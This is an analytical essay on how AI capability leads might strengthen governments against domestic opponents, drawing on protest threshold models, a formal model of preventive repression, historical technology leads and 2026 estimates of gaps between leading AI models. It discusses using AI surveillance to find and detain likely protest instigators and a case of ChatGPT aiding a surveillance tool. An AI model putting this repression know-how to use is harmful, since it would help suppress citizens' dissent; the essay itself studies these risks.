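# Leads in AI capability as a source of government power at home

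## What a lead in AI is and how it could strengthen a government at home

A government has a capability lead in artificial intelligence (AI) when its AI can do things that no rival's AI can yet do. Security experts usually have foreign rivals in mind. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, examines how AI will change relations between nations and cites essays arguing that fast progress could turn even a small head start into a decisive advantage for one country. But a ruler also has rivals at home, including opposition parties, newspapers, judges and sometimes generals. Better AI might help the ruler watch these rivals, stop them from organising, or do without officials who might otherwise side with them. How much of this happens depends on whom the lead is over, how long it lasts and what the government builds with it.

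A lead over other states is the gap between the best AI available to one government and the best available to foreign governments. A lead over the public is the gap between the AI a government can use and the AI its citizens, press and opposition can use. A lead over officials is the gap between the AI a ruler commands and the AI that the rest of the state, including the courts, parliament and army, can use or inspect.

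A government can have any of these leads without the others. For example, the interior ministry of a country with no AI industry might rent a first-rate American model and block everyone else in the country from using it. The ministry would have a lead over the public but not over other states, since the Americans and any government that pays for the model have it too. If the president's office then kept the only logins, and the courts could not see what it asked the model, the president would also have a lead over officials. By contrast, a country whose companies build the world's best model, sell it to every citizen and refuse to export it has a lead over other states but not over its own public.

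Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Pruet and colleagues mean systems that plan, reason and coordinate across many kinds of mental work, in contrast to narrow tools such as image recognition. Much of the AI that police forces use is narrow, so a country can lead in surveillance without leading in frontier models, though the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialised jobs. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Open weights limit a government's lead over both other states and the public, because a rival with enough computers is never further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model. Researchers try to measure that gap in months. Open weights don't remove a government's advantage in data, since a ministry that runs the same model as a newspaper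 still has tax records and camera feeds that the newspaper lacks.

A government that has a capable model also needs time to build a working system on it, connect the data, and oblige somebody to act on the output. This is its adoption time. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on this process of assimilation, and compared an unprepared institution to a guest at a feast who cannot open his jaw. If rivals catch up before the system works, the government loses its lead, though it still ends up with a useful system.

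### Why rulers need helpers and opponents need one another

Rulers depend on soldiers to turn up, clerks to keep the files, informants to report what their neighbours say, and taxpayers to fund all of it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, follows David Hume in treating the power to rule as dependent on the support people show in public. He weights that support by influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and a small group of influential people can bring a government down. In Russia in early 1917, observers thought a revolution was impossible without the army's cooperation, and most believed the army was loyal to the Tsar.

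Opponents face a different difficulty. The police will arrest one person who shouts in a square, but they cannot arrest most of a crowd of a hundred thousand. So it often makes sense to join a protest only once it is large, but every large protest has to start small. Getting past that stage takes coordination, which means getting many people (or, on the government's side, many agencies) to act together.

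### One hundred people in a square

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, reduced this problem to a single threshold per person, the number of others who must join before that person does. At that point the person begins to see more benefit than harm in joining, so the threshold reflects anger, principle, fear of arrest and whether the person has a job to lose. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and Granovetter calls such people instigators.

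Granovetter's main example has 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the police detain the person with threshold 0 that morning, nobody riots, because everyone else is waiting for at least one other person to start. The other 99 people's opinions haven't changed. In Granovetter's own variation, a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, and the riot stops at one rioter.

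In general, detaining the person with threshold k leaves exactly k protesters, because nobody with a higher threshold will then join. Police who detain one person at random will therefore still face about fifty protesters on average. If they detain the fifty most cautious people in the square, the other fifty will all still protest, so detaining just one person with a threshold below fifty would leave fewer protesters.

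This means that a government can substitute knowledge for force. If it can find a few early movers in time, it needs no massacre or large garrison, and most of the public may never notice that anything happened. AI that searches messages, movements and contacts for likely instigators could therefore matter a great deal. But Granovetter warns that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that they depend on the situation. Someone who would lead a protest about a factory closure may sit out one about an election. A detection system has to guess from past behaviour, and since instigators are rare, most of the people it flags may be harmless.

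The crowd of 100 is also less likely to riot than it seems. When Granovetter simulated it with friends having more influence than strangers, the most common result was one rioter. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. In 37% of these crowds there is no instigator, and just over half produce at most one rioter. Many protests therefore fail by themselves, and a secret police that takes credit for the quiet may just be lucky. But crowds keep gathering, and if each has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, there is a 65% chance that at least one in ten will.

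A more serious problem for the police is that people are erratic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replace the fixed trigger with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, people depart from the strict rule about 3% of the time on average. In the square after the instigator's arrest, the person with threshold 1 now has a 45% chance of starting alone, and on average about three of the remaining 99 people will start in the first round.

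In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25% reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Under strict thresholds, three quarters of such groups stalled. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Detaining instigators should therefore work best against small groups and worst against a large population with a shared grievance.

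Threshold models also assume that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to join. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this on university students in Hong Kong in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*. They asked students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest and how many others they expected, with incentives for careful answers. A day before the protest, they told a random subset what others actually planned. Expecting a bigger crowd made students less likely to go. The movement was already under way, so the difficulty of being first had presumably passed, and the result does not refute Granovetter's account of how protests begin. It does suggest that a government that shrinks a crowd may bring out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Granovetter also allows that the arrival of police, which makes joining riskier, makes it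 more attractive to some people.

### What people hide

In the threshold model, people can see how many others have joined, but often they can't see how many would like to. Kuran attributes this to preference falsification, in which people who have come to dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of professing something false. One person's voice has too little effect on the outcome to matter. As the opposition's expected support grows, siding with it becomes safer, and those who privately want change more switch earlier.

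In one of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly opposes the government, and this can last indefinitely. But if people come to believe that more than 20% support the opposition, the most disaffected switch sides, which persuades the next group to switch, and so on until the government has lost everyone. If the opposition has less to offer its supporters, the tipping point is 50%, although the country looks just as calm beforehand.

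In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In June 1978, the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile, told close associates that spring that the Shah would suppress it.

A government that reads private messages on a large scale might avoid the Shah's mistake. It would learn what people think while they remained unaware of one another's views, and it could make concessions early, or detain the angriest, without giving the public signal that sets off the switching. That would be a very valuable lead over the public. But people who know their messages are being read will start to falsify those too, and then the ruler will know as little as before.

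### Stopping protest before it starts

Preventive repression, such as surveillance, censorship and quiet detentions, aims to stop opponents before they act together. Reactive repression punishes them afterwards, typically through shootings and mass arrests. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020; published in *International Organization* in 2021) presents a formal model of how technology affects preventive repression.

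The model has two players. A government chooses how much effort r to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort p to put into mobilising. Neither sees the other's choice first. Repression keeps the opposition from organising with probability S(r). If it fails, the opposition topples the government with probability G(p). The chance that the government falls is therefore

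[1 − S(r)] × G(p).

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government receives 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, and the opposition receives the reverse. Each side also subtracts a penalty for its own effort. Better technology, written as t, reduces the penalty for extra effort on both sides. For example, mobile phones help dissidents find each other and help the police find them.

The main result is that as technology improves, the government always represses more and always becomes more likely to stop the opposition before it can organise. It represses more because repression gets easier and because it expects a better-equipped opposition. Organising also becomes easier for the opposition, but its effort is more likely to be wasted, so it may try harder or give up. The government can therefore become more or less likely to fall.

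Dragu and Lupu work through an example in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The government then falls with probability t/(1 + t²)². They also solve a version in which technology helps only the government, which is the closest thing in their paper to a lead over the public. There the probability is 1/(1 + t)². Putting numbers into their formulas gives:

| Technology level t | Repression (r) if both sides benefit | Chance of downfall if both benefit | Repression (r) if only the government benefits | Chance of downfall if only the government benefits |
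|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

When both sides benefit, the danger to the government grows until t reaches about 0.58 and shrinks after that. When only the government benefits, the danger shrinks throughout. The two versions coincide at t = 1. Above that level, the government falls less often when the opposition has the technology too, because the government responds with so much more repression. After subtracting the cost of that repression, the government still does slightly better with the technology to itself (0.78 against 0.76 at t = 2). These figures depend on functions chosen for convenience, and I would not rely on the exact values, but they show that a government may be able to stay in power without a lead over the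 public, and that a lead may only lower the cost of doing so.

The result assumes that more effort always stops more opponents, so repression causes no backlash and detaining the wrong people does the government no harm. It also treats the government as a single actor. Dragu and Lupu acknowledge that leaders rely on paid agents who may disobey, but in the model these agents are at most part of the cost of repression, and they cannot refuse an order or change sides. The model also assumes that the government and the opposition benefit from a technology at the same moment. In practice, as Dragu and Lupu note, activists often take up a new tool before the bureaucracy does, so slow adoption could help the opposition for some years even if the technology eventually favours the police.

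A government can suppress dissent more easily if it can choose which technologies to allow. It can allow facial recognition, which is of little use to dissidents, and block a messaging app that mostly helps them to organise. These predictions are hard to test because protests that were prevented can't be counted. If fewer protesters are shot, the state may have become less violent, or people may be too afraid to protest.

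### Four routes from AI to power

The most familiar way a lead in AI could strengthen a government at home is through surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers and vans with facial recognition. They argue that AI reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, which then supplies predictive systems that identify dissenters before they mobilise. They found features that enable such uses in democracies as well as autocracies, such as police use of pooled administrative data and human checks that staff did not properly carry out.

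General models can help build such tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI named Operation Peer Review. Users whose accounts OpenAI later banned had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool and to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. Their promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The model was American, so any help it gave these users did not come from a Chinese lead in AI.

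A second way AI could strengthen a government at home is by helping its agencies coordinate. One office may know that a man has bought a train ticket and another that he has signed a petition, but neither acts on it. AI could combine their files and prompt the right official to act. Pruet and colleagues include planning and coordination among the abilities through which frontier AI could change what states can do, though they mostly have strategy abroad in mind. Joining up agencies in this way might also weaken oversight. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under security institutions often escape formal scrutiny, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to hold anyone to account.

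AI could also replace staff such as censors, analysts and riot police, leaving a ruler with fewer people to pay and fewer who might refuse orders. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that unmanned vehicles will be cheap and loyal weapons against protesters. This is the most speculative route, but also the one where a lead over officials matters most, because replacing staff makes a ruler less dependent on helpers like Kuran's lieutenant.

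Finally, AI can shape what people read. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that information threatens rulers less when it criticises them than when it shows citizens what other citizens are likely to do. Censors may therefore allow harsh criticism but remove material that could bring people together. If people get their news and advice from AI models, restrictions built into the models could have a similar effect, and the developer would become a new kind of intermediary. This could discourage protest without changing how large a protest must be before each person would join, as long as people underestimate how many others would take part.

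### The case for organisation and force

Sceptics can point to the many regimes that have lasted for decades with poor technology. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed that even a very badly run government can last indefinitely if its ruling elite stays united. Tullock's examples were Albania and North Korea. Plato similarly thought that revolution becomes possible only when internal dissension or defeat in war weakens the ruling class. Even Georgetown Security Studies Review, which otherwise warns about AI, argues that the strength and support of the coercive apparatus ultimately decide how long an authoritarian government lasts. On this view, a regime's survival depends on whether the party stays disciplined and whether soldiers will shoot, and AI is useful but not decisive.

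There is a good deal of truth in the view that a government survives if its elite is united and willing to shoot, but both conditions are hard to observe until somebody tests them. After any revolution, people can easily conclude that the elite must have been divided. Albania's communists, whom Tullock had used as an example of durability, lost power in 1992.

AI may also improve a ruler's organisation itself, by helping the ruler monitor officers or do without them. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI can create discipline and force where a government lacks them, or only add to what it already has. If AI can only add to them, a well-organised party-state has the most to gain from a lead and a weak ruler has little. In that case, governments with obedient security forces should also be able to suppress their opponents however far they are behind the frontier.

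## How long earlier technological leads lasted

A follower's lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, it was 49 months behind the United States. Anyone planning around a lead needs the forward-looking lag instead, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. This can only be guessed, and American guesses about the atomic bomb were badly wrong.

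### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, collects the American forecasts made in between. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. In September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the probable one.

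The people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and as an engineer he thought building the factories was harder than working out the physics. According to Gordin, he was right about this, and uranium and industry slowed the Soviets most. But Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviet economy would run normally.

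Espionage shortened the lead. The Soviets had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, and their first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. Groves knew more about this spying than the other forecasters did, but he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

Knowing that a bomb would work also helped the Soviets. Ord (2022) explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that many scientists had at first doubted whether to pursue the bomb, because separating the right kind of uranium seemed to need an impossibly large industrial effort. The Americans tried every proposed method of separation, which took about 60% of the budget, and also developed a plutonium bomb at about a third of the cost of the uranium one. After August 1945 a follower could put plutonium first, as the Soviets did.

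The third cause was a crash programme. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. After Hiroshima, Stalin diverted resources from civilians to the bomb, sent prospectors across Central Asia to find uranium, and took heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe. The head of the Soviet programme thought uranium seized in Germany had sped up the first plutonium reactor by about a year.

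Even with spies and terror, the Soviets took four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb, while the Manhattan Project had taken about three and a half. Gordin notes that no country has ever built one faster. Much of the American lead was therefore just the time it takes to build reactors and factories. A rival who steals an AI model has less to build, but still needs the computers to run it.

### What the monopoly was worth abroad

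The atomic monopoly gave the United States little leverage over the Soviet Union. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would pull "an atomic bomb" out of his hip pocket. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* treats this threat as part of a futile strategy. The Soviets also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the Americans far ahead until the details were worked out. Nor did the monopoly prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June. The Soviets never attacked the airlift that supplied the city, possibly in part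 because they feared the bomb.

Adopting the bomb took time. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, so for much of its monopoly it had a proven design but hardly an arsenal. The Soviets, in turn, could not easily deliver a bomb to America when they first tested one. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had both practical weapons and the means to deliver them. Measured by usable weapons, the lead therefore began later than the first American test and lasted longer than the monopoly. Several senior officers wanted to use it for a preventive war. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected that there were not enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

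### What it changed at home

The Manhattan Project gave the president and a few officials a very large lead over the rest of the state. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, turned much of this wartime arrangement into peacetime law. It created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the country's fissionable material. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the Commission released it. The secrecy rule applied to private citizens as well as officials. Anyone who passed on such information in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

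The president also gained more control over the use of atomic weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped on Japan without his express authority. In 1948 he refused to give the military custody of the bombs, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September he approved a policy reserving the decision to use atomic weapons for the president, and his successors have kept it.

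In *Bomb Power* (2010), the writer Garry Wills argues that the bomb changed the American constitution in practice. The Manhattan Project had shown that a president could run a vast enterprise in secret, with money that Congress did not knowingly vote for, and Wills says this became the model for Cold War government. Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a president needs very few people to consent to a nuclear war, whereas a conventional war requires the consent of a great many soldiers, who can refuse to fight. In the terms of the previous section, the bomb reduces the number of helpers a ruler depends on.

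In the historian Alex Wellerstein's more reassuring account of presidential control, Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from generals who might treat it as an ordinary weapon, and an elected civilian seemed the safest person to hold it. This probably explains Truman's decision, but it does not answer Wills's point about the result, since the authority the generals lost went to one man and not to Congress. A better objection to Wills is that presidents were gaining power anyway. Truman went to war in Korea in 1950 without a declaration from Congress, and he fought that war with conventional weapons.

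There is also little evidence that the bomb helped any president against opponents at home. Newspapers went on attacking Truman, and his party lost the presidency in 1952. A government can use AI to monitor a domestic demonstration, but it cannot use an atomic bomb against one. The bomb's domestic effect came through secrecy and the president's control over its use, and it continued after the American monopoly ended. If anything, the Soviet bomb strengthened the case for both, because a president who might have only minutes to respond to an attack could hardly wait for a vote. A government can therefore keep powers at home after it loses the lead over other countries that first justified them.

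People draw opposite lessons for AI from the atomic age. The National Interest (2025) argues that it shows the need for centralised, clear regulation that encourages commercial development, although private companies could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the Act in 1954. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would undermine liberal democracy. The atomic precedent supports their worry about concentrated authority, but the United States continued to hold elections.

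### Other races and Bostrom's table

The atomic monopoly was unusually long. In most of the other famous races between the superpowers, the follower arrived within a year.

| Race | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting any thermonuclear design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
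| Hydrogen bomb, counting only the two-stage design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Human in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

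How long a lead lasted depends a good deal on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 could not be scaled up as the American design could, and the first American in space did not orbit the Earth. Gordin finds the same ambiguity in the atomic forecasts, where "five years" could mean five years until a reactor, a test or a stockpile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a similar table in *Superintelligence* (2014). It lists gaps of roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months for six technologies, the last two being intercontinental missiles and missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. He used this range to consider whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as enough of a lead for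 complete world domination.

Bostrom's answer depends on how fast AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If this takes days, a lead of a few months is plenty. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together. In an intermediate example, the leader starts six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself and progress speeds up, then another three to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is only six months in, still three months short of that point. The follower is six months behind throughout, but the difference in ability has become enormous. A lag in months is therefore a poor measure of power unless one also knows how much the leader gains in those months.

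The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest note to KatjaGrace's summary, replies that new technologies usually spread, because a small group does research more slowly than everyone else combined and normally earns more by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. pimpale adds that systems built like today's language models would take months or years to become superintelligent, which makes it less likely that a single leader would pull far ahead.

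Readers of KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945. One suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner would plausibly use it, and by that standard the United States never had one.

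A ruler faces much smaller opponents at home than abroad. Opposition parties and newspapers don't run crash programmes to develop technology, so a lead far too small to dominate the world might be enough against them. But Christiano's point about selling still applies, because an opposition that can't build a technology can often buy it. A government that wants to prevent this has to restrict the technology or hide it.

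### Leads that governments kept secret

For a long time, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces found it hard to distribute keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that there was no alternative. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears noise, even though the two parties share no key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering one night whether ordinary encryption could work like this, and proving within minutes that it could in theory. He wrote up the proof for colleagues in January 1970.

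Clifford Cocks, a young GCHQ mathematician, found a practical method, which he set out in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks 1973). The recipient picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 7, and announces their product, 35. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the power 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient, who knows the two primes, raises 18 to the fifth power and divides by 7, which leaves 2, then raises 18 to the third power and divides by 5, which also leaves 2. The message must be 2, because that is the only number below 35 that leaves both remainders. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 18 has to find the two primes first, which is easy for 35 but extremely hard for the numbers of about 600 digits in common use today.

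Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, more than six years after GCHQ had come up with it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method in April 1977, 40 months after GCHQ had it. Malcolm Williamson's internal GCHQ paper on a third discovery, a simple way to agree on a key, dates from August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same scheme, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. According to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, GCHQ did not reveal any of this until 1997.

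GCHQ seems to have done almost nothing with its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency found the mathematics but missed its importance. Soldiers rarely need to write securely to strangers, which is what public-key encryption is most useful for. Secrecy also cut the inventors off from help. Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed someone who knew more number theory (Campbell 1999, *Going to war over prime numbers*). An academic could have asked the best specialists in the world. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first read about digital signatures, which grew out of the open research, in *Scientific American*.

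The American secret was more useful to those who kept it. In the early 1970s a team at the computer company IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses used for decades. By 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and studies how the difference changes on its way through the cipher. At each step the cipher mixes the same piece of secret key into both messages, so when the attacker compares the two, the key cancels out:

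(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are the pieces of the two messages, k is the piece of key, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If some differences lead to others unusually often, the attacker can work back to the key.

IBM built defences against differential cryptanalysis into the Data Encryption Standard (DES) but did not explain them. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that they kept quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), because disclosure would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. Many outsiders suspected that the silence hid a back door. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed with several papers. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that broke an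 eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and was faster than trying every key for versions of up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the full cipher has. Biham and Shamir's improved attack on the full cipher was still impractical, because it needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing.

The method had stayed secret for about 16 years, and in that time other designers kept making ciphers that it could break. Murphy attacked FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. How often the NSA used the method against foreign governments or private users is unknown. This kind of lead works only while its targets trust a weak cipher.

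### Did secret leads last longer?

On these figures, governments' leads over the public lasted longer than their leads over rival states. GCHQ and the NSA stayed ahead by about three, six and sixteen years on the three main discoveries, whereas half of Bostrom's six races had gaps of under five months. The hydrogen bomb allows a comparison within a single technology. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb 37 months after the United States did, but the American public got no account of how the design worked until 1979, about 27 years after the first test, when the magazine *The Progressive* published one. The government had used the atomic secrecy law to block the article for months, and gave up after a newspaper printed similar material. The secret was therefore kept from American citizens about nine times as long as from the Soviet state, which had spies, laboratories and a strong reason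 to look for it.

The cryptographic leads probably lasted because few outsiders were looking. Ellis writes that there had been no incentive to search for something so clearly impossible. After Hiroshima, every government had that incentive, even though the details of the bomb stayed secret. Hiding that something can be done therefore seems to protect a lead better than hiding how to do it, and a government that uses its new tool openly gives up that protection.

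Three discoveries are a small sample, and all of them come from one field and from two agencies that worked closely together. A secret lead enters the record only once someone reveals it, and Ellis says that cryptographers normally do so only when secrecy has no further benefit. The record therefore omits leads that are still secret, which makes the recorded average too short. It probably also omits inventions that outsiders matched within weeks, because nobody would bother to announce them 20 years later, and this makes the average too long. The British dates also rest on electronic copies. Campbell reports that GCHQ's security branch would not show historians the originals, although Diffie accepts that the British claim is probably right in substance.

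Bostrom thought that AI might resemble mathematical ideas, which need no new factories, more than it resembles bombs. If so, the cryptographic cases are the better guide to how long a lead in AI might last. But hardly anyone outside the agencies worked on ciphers in 1970, while thousands of researchers at rival companies now look for the same improvements in AI and already know that large ones are possible. Leads between AI models are usually measured in months.

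## How far the leading AI models are ahead of the rest

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 about five months behind the leading American models, using a wider range of tests than Moonshot had published. Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI, suggested that China had more or less caught up. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a week old at the time, on 19 of them. It beat Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic had launched five weeks earlier, on 12.

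### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to look back and count the days between the release of the leader's first model that was as good as the follower's best and the release of that follower's model. This requires a scale that covers models from different years, but a single benchmark rarely stays useful that long. Developers improve their models until nearly all of them get nearly everything right, and the scores then no longer show which models are better.

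The research institute Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply results improve with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Epoch fits the formula to all the models and benchmarks together, so it can place a model that has taken only some of the tests.

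On this scale, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score at 155.5, between those of OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March 2026, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Lines fitted through the best American and Chinese models over time gave a lag of 6.1 months.

The forward-looking lag requires a forecast. When Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic's strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced on 7 April and which scaling01 rated at about 161. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and forecast that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Extending the trend for Moonshot's models alone gave 8.6 months. The backward and forward lags would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate, but they differ here because the Americans had just made a large jump. Nearly all published figures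 are backward-looking.

### Why the estimates range from three months to seven

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about December 2025, every frontier model came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Epoch AI also estimates that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, by an average of four months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and China's best model overall can't be further behind than those, so the Chinese lag has probably shrunk.

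The most careful study of a single skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns that the narrower gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

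*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), measures the gap using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 shows that the American lead over China has fallen to 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000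 points to every model's score would reduce the lead to 1.6%, even though users' votes would be the same. The 39-point gap is more informative because, on a chess-style rating scale like Arena's, it means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Yardstick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models behind American | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
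| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed | ECI | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed | Progress Index | 93 days |
| AI Index, in The Next Web | March 2026 | Chinese models behind American | Users' votes | 39 points |

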